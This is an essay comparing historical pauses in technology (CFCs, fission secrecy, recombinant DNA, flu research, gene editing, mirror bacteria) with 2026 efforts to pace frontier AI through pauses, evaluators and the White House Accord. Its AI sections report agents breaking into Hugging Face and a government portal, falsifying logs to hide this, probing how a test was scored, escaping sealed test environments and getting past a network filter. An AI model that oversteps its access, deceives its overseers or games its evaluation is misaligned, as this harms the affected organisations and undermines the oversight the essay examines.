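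Dialogue Earth takes the opposite view, noting that DuPont patented a way of making the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. The two accounts can be reconciled, because DuPont knew which chemicals might work but had not shown that they were safe or that they worked in real refrigerators. Its spending on substitutes came after the treaty, with over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Producers pooled their toxicity tests while competing to sell the substitutes.

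The treaty also created a market for those substitutes. DuPont expected them to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. CFCs had become cheap and earned thin profits, so a rule that forced everyone to switch could leave DuPont better off. DuPont also preferred a treaty to stricter rules that bound only American companies.

The scientific evidence best explains why DuPont acted in March 1988 and not a year or two later. The treaty, and the substitutes it made profitable, explain why the company could afford to act. The pledge mattered less than the evidence or the treaty, since it had not kept the research going in the early 1980s, but it did give the senators something to quote. DuPont denied that the senators' letter had any effect, but on the day of the announcement its officials visited several senators and not the one who had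 started the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

DuPont later set 1996 as the end date for its CFC production, and it was still making CFCs in 1995, partly at the US government's request. CFCs made up about 2 percent of the company's sales, and in 1992 it said that stopping production would not meaningfully affect its results.

The Montreal Protocol has worked well. Countries had phased out 99 percent of the controlled chemicals by 2017 (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades (WMO 2026), though weather also affects the hole in any single year. The treaty had more trouble with methyl bromide, a pesticide that American strawberry growers kept using under exemptions for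 years after the 2005 deadline. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) compares the two phase-outs and calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers.

### The fission physicists

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself and might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard took the idea to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

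Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had the same result, but Fermi accepted a majority decision to delay printing it. On 31 March Szilard's allies cabled to ask whether the French would delay publication too. Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, so that the submission date showed who was first. Laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan.

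Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact within a week of being asked. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. A mistaken press report had also led them to believe that a group in Washington had already announced the same discovery, and this belief helped to end the agreement. The Washington group had in fact found a different and harmless kind of neutron, and had promised to join the pact.

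The Columbia group released its papers after holding them for about three weeks. In April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). That paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

Physicists returned to secrecy in 1940, with Europe at war. A senior Columbia physicist asked Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi angrily complied. German scientists mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June two researchers in California published a step on the way to plutonium without realising its importance. After other physicists protested, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers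 on fission before printing them. Authors would keep their submission dates as proof of priority and could expect to publish eventually. Within weeks he had stopped all sensitive American publications on fission, without any law or official involvement.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed because the war had changed what physicists wanted and a few editors could block nearly every paper. But Badash (1986) notes in *Nuclear Fission* that the general idea of a fission bomb was already common knowledge in 1939. Secrecy could therefore protect only the details. The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed why. Nobody had agreed to stop the research, and American physicists hid their results from a rival and then built the bomb, so this is a poor precedent for a pause.

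### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments because they were worried about accidents in their own laboratories. Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms, which researchers usually copy inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring experiments that would give bacteria either new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses.

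The request was easy to accept because it covered a few experiments and would last only until scientists had assessed the risks, which the signers proposed to do at a meeting early the next year. No breach is known from those months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions, but the meeting replaced the halt with graded safeguards. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

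The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. Some researchers did break them. In 1977, for instance, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule before NIH had certified it. The team said it destroyed the material and started again. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, after the research had proved less dangerous than people had feared.

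The biologists' agreement at Asilomar did not deal with deliberate misuse and was never meant to restrain a state. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly starting to apply the same techniques to biological weapons, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972.

### Transmissible influenza

In 2011 two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an accident, or someone who copied the methods, could start a pandemic.

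In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their experiments so that governments and the public could discuss the work, but the pause lasted a year. During that time, both teams published their methods after a US advisory board dropped its objection. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, but asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set rules, including the United States, to wait a little longer. The people who wanted to do the experiments decided when the pause began and when it had achieved its purpose, and their critics had no say in either decision.

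The next pause came in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The decision followed a series of accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. Work funded privately or by other countries could go on. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing such projects before funding them, but only a handful ever went through that review.

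A broader US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. Until they did, they were to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful. The order also ended US funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy, so the order still governed federally funded work.

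### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human genome editing wrote that it would be irresponsible to alter embryos that would become children until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and there was broad agreement in society. They did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met, and no scientist had to sign the statement.

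In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans, but none made them public. Almost all researchers condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One scientist had broken the norm against such editing within three years, although most of his field still held to it.

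In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called on countries to ban the implanting of edited human embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. No global agreement followed. China has since made this a crime, and since 2015 Congress has barred US regulators from considering trials. Commercial interest has grown anyway. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive disclosed about $30 million in funding for research on editing embryos, though it said it would not proceed unless it could show the method was safe.

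The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The molecules of life have a handedness, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would use the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such an organism, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, argued that nobody should create one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

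This call reverses the default in DuPont's pledge, because the work stays off limits until someone shows that it is safe. It also came early, since the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and few careers or profits depend on making one. The disagreement is over which earlier steps to restrict. Some chemists want to keep making mirror-image molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they object to limits on intermediate steps such as a mirror version of the machinery that builds proteins. The restraint has held so far, but it hasn't been tested because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet.

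### How AI differs

The main difference between CFC production and AI is how easily a new company can catch up. A new CFC producer needed a chemical plant, whereas an AI company can use published methods, rented computers and models that others have released. Both industries have had few leaders, with fewer than half a dozen large companies dominating CFC production and only a small number building the most capable AI models.

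Profit is an important difference between these earlier cases and AI. DuPont gave up a low-margin product and expected to sell its customers a more expensive one. An AI developer that pauses has no such replacement to sell, and for OpenAI or Anthropic the models are nearly the whole business. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few months of work when the biotechnology industry barely existed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. DuPont is a partial exception, but it acted only when it expected its competitors to face the same limits.

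CFCs were also easy to observe. Companies reported how much they made, and scientists anywhere could measure chlorine levels and ozone loss. Biologists usually reveal what they have done because they want to publish it, although He Jiankui hid his work until the twins were born. An AI company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn of it. In the formal models of rivalry, this kind of concealment undermines pacing.

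Many governments see AI as a source of military power, but none saw CFCs that way. In this respect AI is most like fission, and the physicists who worked on fission agreed only to keep secrets from the enemy. The Asilomar conference took place during the Cold War and did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme.

These cases are also a selected sample. People who argue for restraint remember Montreal and Asilomar because they went well. Suppose 40 industries had promised to stop if their products proved harmful, and four had kept their word. A writer looking for kept promises would find the four and might conclude that such promises usually work. The sample could also understate how often restraint works, because a technology that everyone quietly decided not to develop leaves little record. The cases can show how restraint worked or broke down, but not how often it works.

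| Case | Who disagreed | Promise | Conditional? | Who could defect | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and CFCs | Producers against scientists, campaigners and regulators | Stop production | Yes, on evidence of harm that DuPont judged itself | DuPont | DuPont refused once, announced a phase-out after 13 years and was still producing after 20 | New evidence and a treaty led it to comply |
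| Fission, 1939 | Szilard against Fermi and Joliot-Curie | Delay publication | Yes, on other laboratories doing the same | Any laboratory with a result | About three weeks | The French refusal |
| Fission, from 1940 | A few reluctant physicists against the rest | Submit papers for review | No | Authors and editors | Until official wartime secrecy replaced it | Government control |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists among themselves | Defer two kinds of experiment | Yes, until scientists had assessed the risks | Any suitable laboratory | About seven months | Agreed safeguards, then guidelines |
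| Influenza, 2012 | Flu researchers against biosecurity critics | Pause for 60 days | Not at first | Laboratories that had not signed | One year | The researchers' own decision |
| Influenza, 2014 | The same camps, with the US government | No federal money | Yes, until a new policy was ready | Laboratories with other funding | Three years, with exemptions | A review system |
| Edited babies | Scientists who wanted to wait against a few who did not | No births from edited embryos | Yes, on safety and public agreement | Any skilled fertility team | Just under three years | He's secret experiment |
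| Mirror bacteria | Mainly chemists and biologists, over where to stop | Create none | Yes, unless evidence shows they are safe | Nobody yet | Since December 2024 | Still in place |

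## What AI developers and their critics have agreed so far

In 1974 biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments, and the colleagues did. The first people to ask AI developers for a pause were mostly outsiders, and no leading developer agreed.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Elon Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. Sam Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The laboratories did not pause, and Musk launched xAI during the six months.

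The institute went further in October 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI, signed alongside people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The heads of the leading US companies did not sign, and their companies kept developing AI. Nobody had the job of deciding when the two conditions had been met. The critics didn't say in either document what they would concede if AI proved less dangerous than they feared, so a developer that agreed would have given something up for nothing in return.

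### The Hugging Face attack and the employees' statement

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week later. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

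Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing. The reason they gave was that competition puts each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

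The comments they attached show that they agreed on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic called an American-backed effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world, which sounds closer to an argument for American leadership than for a halt. Shengjia Zhao of Meta asked for responsibility and thoughtfulness but didn't mention slowing down. All four asked for a way to slow AI development, but they might well disagree about when to use it.

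Schulman also signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would hold back if it expected the others to. A public list of signatories from rival companies gives each company some reason to expect this, but it doesn't commit any of them to hold back.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

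On 12 September, Amodei went beyond the statement he had signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents could do outside their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with the wrong goals could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

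The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The plan would not stop training, but Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

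Amodei's rivals answered within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman also promised that OpenAI would adopt evaluators with employee-like access.

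Musk then qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about the danger Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and not on sale. It would also add to the concealment that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

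Mark Zuckerberg was the least enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### Pauses that companies made alone

Zuckerberg had a point, because the only slowdowns of 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI's two-week pause in August and Anthropic's own pause both came before Amodei's essay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered the systems of real organisations.

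OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter on the 20th and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

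These pauses are evidence that a company can slow down while its rivals continue, but poor evidence that a critic could have bargained for them. In each case the company decided to stop after an accident, and it alone decided how much to stop and for how long. A critic who had ended his campaign in June in return for "a pause if something goes wrong" would have received one, but he could not have objected if the company had chosen two days instead of two weeks.

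The attack also tests Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that a shock would produce a competent response. Companies paused, employees and executives spoke up, and within three months six companies had signed an agreement at the White House. These steps were more than token, but none of them obliges anyone to stop after the next attack.

### The case against slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the leading country gains lasting power over the others, a pause that lets China catch up is itself a disaster. Someone can hold this view and still take accidents seriously.

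Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down, and that China would pull ahead if they slowed by more. This limit is a problem for his plan, because he wants an extra year or two. If the lead were six months, as in Gan's example of two countries, democracies could safely slow down by only six months.

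The size of the lead is disputed. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Amodei would extend the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. But this makes his third step harder, because he would be asking China to cooperate in a slowdown while trying to hold it back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of the governance of AI.

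The other objection concerns Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the rate of progress would tend to keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic at or near the top. Karpf still wants rules, but he wants someone other than a leading company to set them.

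David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt.

Daring an AI company to slow down is an unreliable test of whether its fears are sincere. A sincere company might refuse to slow down alone because it expects its rivals to use the time, while an insincere company that was comfortably ahead might slow down for a few weeks to look good. If the companies slow down together, their customers can sue them, as four already have. It is still reasonable to suspect the companies' motives. A company that profits from a rule shouldn't be the only one to write it, even if its fears are real.

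### The White House Accord

The agreement that followed was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman. It sets out four layers of control, from a company's own monitoring of its models to an independent board committee, but doesn't mention speed. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies are committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them, and "it may make sense" to turn them into law later.

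Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The six companies could therefore hire six auditors who test different things, and nobody could rank the results. The signatories' regular meetings might eventually produce a shared standard.

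Its vocabulary may also cause confusion. On the day he signed, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Critics who signed the 2025 statement used nearly the same word for a machine that outperforms people at almost everything. Any future promise to stop before "super intelligence" would have to define the term, which could now mean either that machine or an ordinary chatbot.

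On 3 December officials met the six companies and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place, including controls that keep models out of systems they should not access. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement carried by CNA.

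Outsiders could check most of these milestones if the companies published what they had done, which is an improvement on the Accord itself. But a company could hire an auditor on time, receive a damning report in February and still meet every deadline. The milestones cover who examines the models, not what a company must do if an auditor finds that it can't control one. The Accord does require companies to fix the problems they find, but it relies on each company's own board to enforce this.

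Trump has also set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline, about 1 February, falls just after the last of the companies' deadlines, so the officials could consider whether the companies had met them.

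### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are the one part of Amodei's plan that companies have begun to carry out. Amodei expects good practices to spread through competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He claims that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks the standard Anthropic is aiming for is still far too low.

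Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

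The arrangement with METR is much stronger. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, when METR tested OpenAI's Sol in June, OpenAI had to approve the report.

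Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Most of Anthropic's evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, and their tasks differ a good deal.

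| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far, and test the monitoring | Not announced |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not announced |

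Several researchers think the arrangement falls well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also said they feared the company was backing away from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

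OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The terms give the assessors some protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

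Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he concludes that Altman has not kept his word. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz's conclusion fits the public record better than OpenAI's explanation about missing standards, since Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR more access a month earlier. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still catch up.

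In a bargain between a company and a critic, the length of evaluators' access matters as much as its depth. If Apollo's four months began on the day of the announcement, its team will leave in mid-March 2027, but a promise that runs until the end of 2029 requires evaluators to be on site when the trigger occurs. Amodei called for permanent evaluators in his essay partly for this reason.

### The United States and China

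Amodei's third step has also made some progress. After a summit in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

The announcement gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement also left open which incidents would count and what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely case was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as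 an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might learn about an escaped agent too late to warn anyone.

On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China had established an AI dialogue and were setting up the channel. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but did not announce a threshold for using the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him directly.

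### How the agreements score

| Item | Trigger | Stated action | Judge | Penalty | Signatory from the opposing camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None, since the pause was to start at once | Six-month pause | None | None | No leading developer |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Only for lifting the ban | Ban | None | None | No head of a leading US developer |
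| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Ask the government to help build tools | None | None | No |
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September 2026 | Accidents, but not ones named beforehand | Stop some training or testing | The company | None | No |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, September 2026 | None | Admit evaluators; slow down by an unstated amount | Evaluators, for safety practices only | None | No, only rivals |
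| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Controls and audits, with dates since December | Each company's auditor and board | None | Yes, Trump and Amodei |
| Evaluator agreements, October and November 2026 | None | Give access and allow reports | METR, Apollo and others | Bad publicity | No |
| US–China channel, since September 2026 | A serious incident, not yet defined | Warn the other side | None | None | Rival states, not camps |

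None of these is a bet between opposed camps. The open letters and *Pacing the Frontier* are requests by people who already agreed on what to ask for, though on little else. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction that each said he already favoured, and their companies are rivals but not on opposite sides of a dispute about the danger.

The Accord comes closest to an agreement between the opposed camps. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Zuckerberg saw no need for a joint slowdown, yet both signed the same text as Amodei. They could sign it because audits appeal to people with very different forecasts. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both favored them too. The Accord is a compromise rather than a bet, because nothing in it depends on whose forecast comes true. The channel with China has the form of a conditional commitment, but the two governments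 haven't said what would trigger it, and the action is only a warning.

Sacks and Amodei could have made a bet in September, but neither is known to have proposed one. Amodei had given a date for his fear that agents would take over other people's computers, and Sacks had publicly doubted Amodei's motives. Sacks could have promised to support compulsory outside testing if an auditor confirmed by September 2027 that an agent had kept itself running outside its developer's control for a week. In return, Amodei could have promised to drop his request for an antitrust waiver if no auditor had confirmed this by then.
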